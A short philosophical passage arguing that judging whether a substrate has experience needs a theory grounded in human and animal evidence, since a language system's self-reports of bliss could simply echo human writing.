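We could learn little from testing a small amount of the substrate until we had a theory of which physical states produce experience, supported by evidence from humans and animals. Asking the substrate how it felt would not be enough, because a mind without language could not answer, and a system with language might have learned to describe bliss from human writing.

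Such a theory would settle the credence of someone whose doubts are about the facts, but not of someone whose doubts are moral.
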